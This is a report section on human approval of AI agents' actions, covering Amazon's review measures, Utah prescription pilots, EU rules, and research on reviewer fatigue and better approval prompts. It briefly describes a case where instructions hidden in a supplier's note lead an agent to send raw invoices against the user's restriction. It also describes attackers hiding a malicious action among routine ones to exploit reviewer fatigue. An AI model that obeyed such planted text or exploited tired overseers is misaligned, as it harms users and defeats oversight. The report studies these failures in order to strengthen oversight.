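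### The figures Amazon hasn't published

Amazon has not published outage or error rates from before and after the March measures. Even a drop in outages in April would not have shown that human review was the cause. Companies tend to tighten their rules after an unusually bad week, and the next week is likely to be better whatever they do. The reset also combined human reviews with documentation and automated checks, so any of them could have produced an improvement. It may also have slowed releases, leaving fewer changes that could cause an outage.

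A useful comparison would count serious incidents per thousand changes on the 335 systems and on similar ones outside the reset. It would also record how often reviewers rejected a change and whether they were right. In the memo, Terkowitz acknowledges that long-term outcomes take time to appear and are hard to separate from other trends, and calls counts of code changes and reviews deeply flawed measures.

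The Claude Code team at Anthropic uses a more suitable target, the least human review time that doesn't lead to more incidents or more changes that have to be undone (Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*). Amazon presumably has the records to use the same target, since it routinely investigates its outages and reviews them at weekly meetings.

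## Business deployments: where approval is kept, narrowed or dropped

Companies also use agents to answer customers, obtain approval from health insurers, open bank accounts and renew prescriptions. In 2025, people seem to have supervised this work more closely than many developers supervise their coding agents. But human review is expensive, and some organisations plan to reduce it in stages. In the best-documented case, prescription renewal in Utah, doctors still approved every renewal as of October 2026.

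### Short runs and human checks

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, conducted between July and October 2025. The main survey results cover 86 systems that were in use or in a pilot, most often in technology, finance and corporate services. In 68% of these systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied on people to check whether the output was correct.

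Respondents could skip questions, so the first figure comes from 60 systems and the second from 31. Even with a random sample, the true share could plausibly be from 56% to 79% for the first and from 57% to 86% for the second. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited through their own networks and agent-building events. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common these practices are. The data are also more than a year old.

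Neither figure measures approval steps. An agent that takes six steps to look up an order and then answers a customer has taken fewer than ten steps before a person responds, even if nobody could have refused any of them. Claude Code averaged about ten actions per instruction, so a coding agent in bypass mode could also fall within the 68%. The 74% includes checks during development as well as in daily use. Respondents could name several methods, and 52% of the systems used a model to judge the output.

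In the interviews, one team described an agent that suggests fixes for faults in live computer systems, and engineers decide whether to carry them out. Another agent can only read data and write fault reports. Agents that deal with people outside the company often follow a fixed sequence of actions and need human approval at critical steps. Of the 20 systems, 16 followed a workflow that people had laid out in advance, so their developers could decide where a person was needed.

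Approval also slows these companies down less than it slows a programmer at a terminal. Fifteen of the 20 systems didn't have to respond immediately, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. An insurance request can wait an hour for a reviewer, but a voice agent on a customer call can't pause for a supervisor's approval, so it needs limits that work without a supervisor.

Some teams had narrowed human review. A model scored its confidence in each answer, experts reviewed the low-scoring answers, and people checked a random sample of the rest. This saves a lot of work, but if a wrong answer gets a high confidence score, a person sees it only if it is in the sample.

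In a more recent example, TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* reports that people at the IT services company Cognizant must approve transactions that meet criteria such as legal or ethical risk. As trust in the agents grows, the company is letting them make more decisions alone and calling in a person for unusual cases. Sometimes another agent decides which cases are unusual. Cognizant gave no error rates from before or after the change.

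### What companies say they will do

TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI* reports a widely repeated figure that 57% of IT leaders expect to remove humans from the loop within a year. The article doesn't name the source, which is a survey of 200 senior executives and IT vice-presidents by Extreme Networks, a company that sells networking equipment and software. The article's author is a technology chief there.

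The public summary of Extreme Networks' *State of AI for Networking 2026* includes neither the 57% figure nor the question behind it. The company's blog does report a 57%, but as the share of organisations that expect measurable results from AI within weeks. The two figures may match by coincidence. Without the question, readers cannot tell whether "the loop" meant every decision about a company's network or only routine repairs.

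Even if the figure is right, it describes what managers of computer networks expect, so it doesn't show that banks plan to stop checking loans. Extreme Networks also sells AI for running networks, so it benefits if customers think their competitors are about to automate.

The survey has weaker evidence of what companies have already done. It found that 79% had deployed agents, for tasks such as troubleshooting and security, but a company whose agent suggests a repair and waits for an engineer's approval would count too. In a Deloitte survey that TechTarget cites, 74% of companies planned to deploy agents within two years and 21% said they had a mature way of governing them. Neither figure measures how many companies have removed an approval step.

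### What human review costs

Businesses have a financial reason to remove people from oversight. *Where AI agents pay off*, by the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that for a bank's customer service agent, human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the running costs that grow with the number of cases. The charge for using the language model makes up only 20 to 25%. When an agent helps to open bank accounts, McKinsey expects risk and other experts to review 10 to 20% of its runs.

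If the cost of review rises and falls with the number of cases reviewed, halving that number would cut variable costs by 35 to 37.5%:

| For every $100 of variable cost today | Human review | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review makes up 70% | $70.00 | $30.00 | $100.00 |
| The same agent with half the reviews | $35.00 | $30.00 | $65.00 |
| Review makes up 75% | $75.00 | $25.00 | $100.00 |
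| The same agent with half the reviews | $37.50 | $25.00 | $62.50 |

Halving the price of the model would save only 10 to 12.5%, so a manager who has to cut costs will look at the reviewers first. Many managers do have to cut costs. McKinsey Quarterly's *Is that AI agent worth it?* reports that a fifth of respondents to one survey said their organisations had limited their use of AI because of its running costs.

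The saving is smaller once fixed costs are included. In another McKinsey example, an agent that helps open 2,500 accounts a year costs $10,000 to $15,000. Doubling the number of accounts adds about $5,000, which implies a variable cost of roughly $2 per account. If review makes up the same 70 to 75% of the variable cost here, it costs about $7,000 to $7,500 a year at 5,000 accounts. Halving that would save around $3,600 of a $15,000 to $20,000 total, or about a fifth. A single fraudulent account that a reviewer would have stopped could cost the bank more than this saving.

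Assuming that costs scale with the number of cases probably also overstates the savings. A bank would presumably drop the easy reviews first, and those take the least time, so halving the number of reviews would save less than half the cost.

Companies can also save money without changing any approval rule, by shortening each review. For 5,000 accounts, reviewing 10 to 20% of them for $7,000 to $7,500 comes to $7 to $15 per review. At $60 an hour, a wage invented for illustration, that pays for 7 to 15 minutes of a reviewer's time. Halving the time per review would save as much as halving the number of reviews. The approval step would be unchanged on paper, but the reviewer would have less time to find problems.

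McKinsey's figures are consultants' estimates, and the mix of costs will differ between companies. McKinsey estimates that agents can lower the full cost of opening an account from $50–$150 to about $10–$30, with two to four human teams still overseeing the work. By this estimate, companies can get most of the saving while keeping human review, which is a reason not to rush to remove it.

### Utah: renewing prescriptions

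Utah is testing a more careful way to reduce review, in which doctors approve each decision until the company has shown that they agree with its system. Doctronic, a health technology company, uses AI to renew prescriptions. The system checks the earlier prescription, asks the patient about side effects and changes in health, and then either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

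Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot in Utah began in January 2026 under an agreement signed the previous October. According to Healthesystems, the original plan was for physicians to review renewals for the first 250 patients before the renewals went to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the system would send renewals directly to pharmacies and physicians would review every one afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases. A 10% sample would miss most of the errors that physicians could recognise in a full review, though even a full review might find them too late.

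The state has since lengthened the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Doctronic must now complete 250 prescriptions in each group of medications and get the state's approval before that group can advance. Under the old rule, 250 prescriptions in total would have been enough. The system could originally renew 191 drugs, so that averaged little more than one prescription per drug, and a dangerous mistake with a rarely used drug might never have come up. The state also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the list.

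Results from the first five months are encouraging but hard to interpret. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. When the system passed a case to a doctor, the doctor considered this appropriate 69% of the time and overcautious 31%.

Fierce Healthcare also reports a higher figure, with either the first physician or a second one finding 97% of the recommended renewals appropriate. But the second physician reviewed only renewals that the first had not approved, so this check could only raise the agreement rate. A fair check would also give the second physician some renewals that the first had approved, in case the first had missed something.

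The physicians work with Doctronic, and they judged each renewal from information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a second medicine, the physician might have no reason to object. Automation bias could also have raised the agreement rate, though the physicians did question 9% of the recommendations. The state has begun an independent review.

Doctronic may also change the system before doctors step back. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after seeing how often it was overcautious. That could help patients who need their medicine, but the agreement rate measured before the change wouldn't apply to the new version.

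The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. It argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, because doses may need adjusting and new drug interactions can appear. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that a physician approves every renewal in the first phase. That answers the board's concern for now, but the pilot is meant to find out whether this approval can end.

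Doctors remain formally responsible afterwards because each renewal carries a physician's name, but that physician may not have looked at the case. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title, commits the state not to enforce certain professional-conduct rules against a prescriber who relies on the system and has no direct contact with the patient, though patients can still sue.

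About three months into Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits yet. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon, but in October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that doctors still had to approve every renewal. All the published results therefore describe the system with human approval. The agreement's first term ended in October, and the pilot needs a new state decision to continue.

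### Acne prescriptions and the 95% threshold

A newer Utah pilot has a clearly stated threshold for reducing physician review. Since 5 October 2026, an app from Nolla Health has chosen acne creams and gels for adults using photographs of their faces and answers about their health. Unlike Doctronic's system, it can choose a patient's first prescription. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), review can be reduced only if physicians agree with at least 95% of the app's prescriptions and the app doesn't miss a single "hard stop", a case in which the patient isn't eligible for the drug and a physician has to take over.

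HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes the stages:

| Patients | When physicians review |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Before the prescription goes out |
| Next 400 | Weekly, after it has gone out |
| All later patients | Monthly, for a sample of at least 10% |

The second condition matters more, because agreement on ordinary cases is weak evidence of agreement on rare, dangerous ones. But 100 patients are too few to test it well. If ten of them should trigger a hard stop and the app catches all ten, it could still miss up to a quarter of such cases in general, because an app with that miss rate would have about a 5% chance of catching ten in a row.

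Whether Doctronic's system passes also depends on how Utah counts agreement. If the state applied the 95% threshold to Doctronic's results, the system would fail based on the first physician's 91% agreement but pass based on the combined 97%.

The monthly sample in the last stage is useful for noticing that the app has become worse, but it protects few individual patients. If 5 of 1,000 prescriptions were wrong and physicians checked a random 100, they would have a 59% chance of seeing none of the five. Missed errors are easier to accept for acne creams, whose likely side effects are redness and peeling, than for heart medicine. Nolla doesn't appear to have published an agreement rate yet, or any results from prescriptions issued without prior review.

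### What the rules require of a reviewer

Legal duties may not be the main reason companies keep people involved. When Pan and colleagues asked developers about their top priority, 38% named technical performance, including reliability, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Still, the law limits how far companies can reduce human involvement in some fields, and European rules require reviewers to do more than click to approve.

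The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as refusing a loan. Under guidance from European regulators, a company can't avoid the restriction by having an employee approve each result as a formality. The employee must consider the relevant information and have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

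But the GDPR doesn't always require approval in advance. A company may fully automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, if the person has explicitly consented or if another law allows it. In the first two cases, the person can demand that a human review the decision and can contest it. A bank could therefore lawfully replace a reviewer who sees every application with one who sees only complaints, though applicants who don't realise something went wrong won't complain.

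Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the problem behind much rubber-stamping. A separate article requires the companies that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act requires oversight in proportion to the risk, which can mean monitoring instead of approving each action. It is stricter for some biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

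These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for hiring and credit, and August 2028 for regulated products. A lender with an agent that assesses applicants already has to comply under the original timetable, but could have another year under the postponed one.

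Outside these areas, rules written specifically for agents are still new. The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international agreement on research priorities led by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), lists human oversight among ten principles for managing agents and notes that ways of governing agents are only beginning to emerge.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, urges financial institutions in its guidelines to match their controls to the risk, according to *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times by a technology executive at the database company MongoDB. A further framework covers how institutions can authorise an agent's actions, record them and pass them to a person. The executive suggests that suspected fraud, a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new recipient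 may need human judgement, while an agent that only assembles documents within tight permissions may not need a reviewer. On this view, a bank can drop an approval step that controls no particular risk, but it should be able to explain what each remaining step is for.

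## Proposals to keep human approval and test whether it works

Approval steps may be worth keeping and improving because most of the poor results come from a single design, in which short, technical prompts interrupt people who are busy with something else and who rarely learn whether an approval was a mistake. In experiments that changed some of those conditions, people caught far more problems. People can also use knowledge that an automated reviewer lacks. And if people stop reviewing altogether, nobody will be in practice when a hard case arrives.

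Researchers have proposed asking for approval less often, showing people more information and testing whether they are paying attention. There is much less evidence that these changes work than that ordinary approval prompts fail.

### How supervising an agent can weaken the supervisor

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with use because "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who uses an agent has to supervise it while doing their own work. The agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent summary. They also do less of the underlying work themselves and gradually lose the skill they would need to spot a mistake. An accountant who has let an agent reconcile the books for a year may approve an odd entry without noticing it.

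Training could make this worse. Developers often train and evaluate models using people's reactions. If they count every approval as a success, a tired person's click rewards the agent as much as a careful decision does. Over time, training could favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, even if no developer intends it, and the next reviewer would become less careful. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a potential feedback loop and don't measure it in a real agent. They recommend checking approvals against an independent measure of review quality before using them for training.

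Their paper is a position paper and reports no experiment. It cites older research on automation, developers' accounts of losing focus, and early studies of how AI affects thinking. This evidence supports parts of the argument, but no study of people who approve an agent's actions appears to have run long enough to show whether their skills and the share of problems they catch decline together.

The closest evidence comes from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests over seven months. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and reviewers wrote fewer comments. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient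 in general. But the agents received updates that year and may have begun to write better code. The study didn't measure code quality, so it can't rule out that the reviewers were right to approve more.

Some people expect users to adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, whereas an agent asks them to approve an action in the middle of a plan. That is a good reason to expect users to find it harder to adapt, but it doesn't show that they will fail.

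### Making people think before they approve

Several of their remedies deliberately slow reviewers down. A reviewer might have to record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before approving. Having to give a reason makes it harder to approve something without thinking.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways to delay an AI's suggestions, with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and others saw it only if they clicked a button. Overall, people were less likely to follow wrong suggestions with these designs than when they saw the suggestion and an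 explanation immediately, though they still followed some. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. People who enjoy mental effort benefited most.

The effect may not hold for other kinds of work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

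Deciding first also suits some approval steps better than others. A clerk can decide on a refund amount before seeing the agent's figure, but a developer who had to write each command first would be doing the agent's job. Reviewers can give a reason for approving any command, but they can also enter the same stock phrase every time. Even a 30-second wait would add ten minutes to a session with 20 prompts. Companies therefore have to save these methods for a few important decisions.

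Other remedies change who reviews the work and when:

| Remedy | Intended benefit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Review related actions as a batch | People see how the actions fit together | In tests of finished work, people still missed about half the errors or more |
| Take breaks and rotate reviewers | Less fatigue | People caught less later in Anthropic's test, but it didn't include breaks or rotation |
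| Do some of the work without AI | People keep the skills they need to judge it | Research on skill loss supports the idea, but there is no known trial with agents |
| Choose a reviewer who gains nothing from approval | Less pressure to say yes | No known trial with agents |

### A limit on one person's attention

Each request may also make a reviewer worse at judging the next. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, expresses this as a formula. A guard, which is software that gives each action a risk score, lets low-scoring actions run and sends the rest to a person. The person's reliability, *r*, is the chance that they stop a dangerous action that reaches them:

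*r*(*l*) = max(*r*_min, 1 − *s* × max(0, *l* − *C*))

- *l* is the number of requests the person has handled so far.
- *C* is the person's capacity, or how many requests they can handle before they start to tire.
- *s* is the reliability they lose with each further request. Turan sets it at 0.02, or two percentage points.
- *r*_min is the lowest their reliability can fall. Turan sets it at 0.2.

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is 100% reliable for the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per request until request 65, then stays at 20%.

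Turan asks readers to compare a guard that sends five requests a day with one that sends 500. In the table, an agent proposes 500 actions a day, ten of them dangerous, and the reviewer starts fresh each morning with a capacity of 25. The number of dangerous actions each guard sends is invented, and they are assumed to be spread evenly through the day's requests.

| Requests sent to the person | Dangerous actions among them | Average reliability | Dangerous actions stopped |
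|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 100% | 3.0 |
| 25 | 7 | 100% | 7.0 |
| 100 | 9 | 56% | 5.0 |
| 500 | 10 | 27% | 2.7 |

Sending all 500 requests gives the worst result, even though the person sees all ten dangerous actions. The guard that sends five requests does better only because three of them are dangerous. If only two had been dangerous, it would have done worse than sending all 500. Sending fewer requests therefore helps only if the software is good at picking out the dangerous ones.

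In Turan's own test, the guard was not very good at separating dangerous actions from safe ones. Turan labeled 125 agent actions, many of them deliberately difficult, and had a language model score their risk. To catch every dangerous action, the guard had to send the person nearly all the safe ones too. With a reviewer capacity of 25, the best setting still sent the person 64% of the actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57% when the guard sent everything.

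The actions and the model's scores are real data, but the reviewer's fatigue is assumed. Turan says that the peak in safety follows from the assumed curve and that confirming it would require a study of people. The idea of a tiring reviewer comes from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), which also simulates the person during training, making wrong answers more likely as fatigue from the workload builds up. Turan's formula has no term for recovery, so breaks don't reduce the simulated reviewer's fatigue.

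The assumption that the reviewer starts out perfect is also far too generous. In Anthropic's test, the catch rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. At those rates, the reviewer with 25 requests would stop about 1.2 of the ten dangerous actions, and the one with 500 would stop about 0.6. Fewer requests would still be better, but even with 25, almost nine of the ten would get through.

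Turan also had a language model play three reviewers: a cautious person, a pragmatic one and a strict compliance officer. They agreed only moderately about which actions were risky, with a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Some of this disagreement was built into the roles, so the figure doesn't show how much real reviewers would disagree. If they do disagree, a company has to decide what counts as dangerous before it can measure a catch rate.

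An attacker could also exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding a malicious action among routine ones. In Turan's simulation, a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the malicious action through 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. A guard that sent only 26% kept the reviewer alert for about 100 routine actions.

### Choosing when to ask

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the CHI 2026 conference on human–computer interaction, looks for the best moments within a single task to ask the user to check the agent's work. Checking every step wastes time, but if people check only at the end, an early mistake can spoil every later step. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without an error only about 35% of the time.

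When eight people tried existing agents, they usually dealt with mistakes in the same way. They checked the result, looked through the steps for the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited for it to redo the rest. Zhou and colleagues estimate how long each part takes. If the user has confirmed everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*, the expected time to finish the task is:

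*T*(*i*, *j*) = confirm + P(no error) × *R*(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*) × [find + correct + redo + *R*(*m* − 1)]

Here *R*(*j*) is the shortest expected time for the rest of the task after step *j*, and the sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. The software works backwards from the end of the task to find which steps to check so that the expected total time is shortest. In one example, the agent has a 70% chance of getting each of the first two steps right, and chances of 90%, 85% and 85% on the next three. Once the user has confirmed step 1, the model places checks after steps 2, 3 and 5.

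Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people and a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with the model's checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. The model's checks cut task time by about 29% when the mistake came early, but added 4.5% when it came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the extra checks.

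The study shows that well-timed checks can save work, but it doesn't show that they prevent harm. The model measures a mistake by the time needed to redo the work, which doesn't account for mistakes that can't be undone, such as sending an email to the wrong person. It also assumes that people recognise an error when they check, but people failed to find one in 5 of the 40 trials with existing agents. As an agent becomes more accurate, the model calls for fewer checks, even if the remaining mistakes are serious. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

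### Showing what an action would complete

A well-timed approval prompt still fails if it doesn't show what a command would do, as happened in some of the damage reports collected for *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes a harder case, in which even the action's immediate effect looks harmless. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note mislead the agent into copying the raw invoices into a file called "report.csv" and asking to send it to the auditor. The request seems fine because the recipient is correct and the file name looks normal.

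The researchers' proposed prompt shows the user's original restriction, the exact file and recipient, and a sentence explaining that the file contains raw invoice rows. It also links to the earlier steps that support this. The information comes from a separate record of what the agent did, so it doesn't depend on the agent's account.

The researchers compared four prompts, each with 20 people who made 12 decisions:

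| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Description and exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

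Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organising those facts around the consequence seemed to help further, but after statistical adjustment the difference plausibly ranged from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When the danger depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the new prompt.

Participants in this study read statements that the researchers knew were correct. In a separate test, the software that would produce such statements detected 89.2% of 120 violations. If it missed a violation in real use, a clear and confident prompt could reassure the reviewer instead of warning them. The researchers want to test this next.

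The same software can also use the information that improves approval prompts to block actions without asking anyone. In a test with one agent, this cut runs with an unauthorised effect from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the number of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 104 to 100. The researchers suggest asking people mainly about cases where the software lacks the evidence to decide.

### Whether better prompts use up too much attention

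The main objection to these designs is that every prompt, however good, uses some of the same limited attention. The consequence prompt took about twice as long to answer as the short description, and people found it more demanding. Someone with ten minutes a day for approvals can answer about 37 short prompts or 18 consequence prompts.

Suppose the agent makes 37 requests that day, and any request the person has no time to review goes through. With short prompts, the person reviews every request and stops 45% of the dangerous actions. With consequence prompts, the person has time for only 18 requests and stops 76% of the dangerous actions among them. If the software picks those 18 at random, they will include about half of all the dangerous actions, so the person stops about 37% of the total, fewer than with short prompts. If the software picks well enough to include 90% of the dangerous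 actions, the person stops about 68%. Consequence prompts stop more dangerous actions than short prompts once the 18 requests include roughly 60% of them.

This calculation assumes that people stay equally alert all day, but each participant in the experiment made only 12 scored decisions. Half the requests were unsafe, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would keep reading the longer prompt after a month of harmless requests.

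People also don't automatically spend the time saved by fewer prompts on checking more carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who saw ten prompts were no better at blocking overreach than those who saw 18. Making checking easier may matter more. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

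Refusing an action should be easy too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A company that asks for a written reason only when someone refuses therefore encourages approval. Asking for a reason either way, or only before approving the riskiest actions, would be better.

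### Testing the reviewers

A bank cannot learn from these experiments whether its own staff are paying attention. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes exercises that test whether people recognise mistakes in an AI's advice. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author is a former acting head of a US bank regulator, applies a similar idea to approval steps. It proposes a standard record of what an agent may do and how well its safeguards work.

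Under this proposal, a bank that describes an agent as needing human approval for every important action would have to prove it. The bank's records should show that reviewers take time over decisions and sometimes change or refuse what the agent proposes. If they show that reviewers approve by reflex, the bank would have to put the agent in a more autonomous category, regardless of the agent's settings.

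The most direct way to test human approval is to plant an error. For example, the software could change an invoice number in a payment request and check whether the clerk notices. If the clerk approved the payment, the software would stop it before any money moved. Anthropic tested 1,053 people in much the same way.

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | How often people notice errors of that kind | Whether they would notice a different or subtler error |
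| Time to decision | That some approvals were too fast for anyone to have read the request | Whether someone who took longer was reading |
| Rejection rate | Whether people ever refuse, and whether this changes | Whether the refusals were right, or what people missed |
| Edit rate | Whether people engage with the details enough to change them | Whether the changes mattered, or whether people missed a bigger problem |

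Review time is particularly easy to misread. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median time between a pull request's submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while reviewers wrote fewer comments. Reviewers probably didn't spend all that time reading, and the requests may just have waited longer in a queue. A company should measure from when the reviewer opens the request, although this would still include any breaks the reviewer takes.

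The measures are more useful together. Suppose a payments team catches 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, and in the same month correctly refuses 18 real requests. If the real errors were about as hard to spot as the planted ones, there were about 30 of them, and 12 got through. But with only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, so between 4 and 32 real errors could have got through. With 200 planted errors and the same catch rate, the estimate would narrow to between 9 and 16 missed errors.

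Few companies could plant 200 errors for each employee, so the results are better suited to judging an approval step than an individual reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use to evaluate performance. Staff could also learn to satisfy the measure, for instance by waiting twenty seconds before clicking "approve". Hsu and colleagues call for worker protections. They say researchers still need to find out which patterns in the records indicate careful review and whether these tests predict how people respond to unusual real cases.

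Mitchell and colleagues suggest that when a reviewer misses an error, the company could give that person a break, a different task or more training. It could also improve the prompt or send the reviewer fewer requests. Under the proposal by Hsu and colleagues, a bank whose reviewers kept approving by reflex could no longer count their approval as a safeguard. It would have to show instead that the agent asks for help at the right moments and that a person can take over in time.
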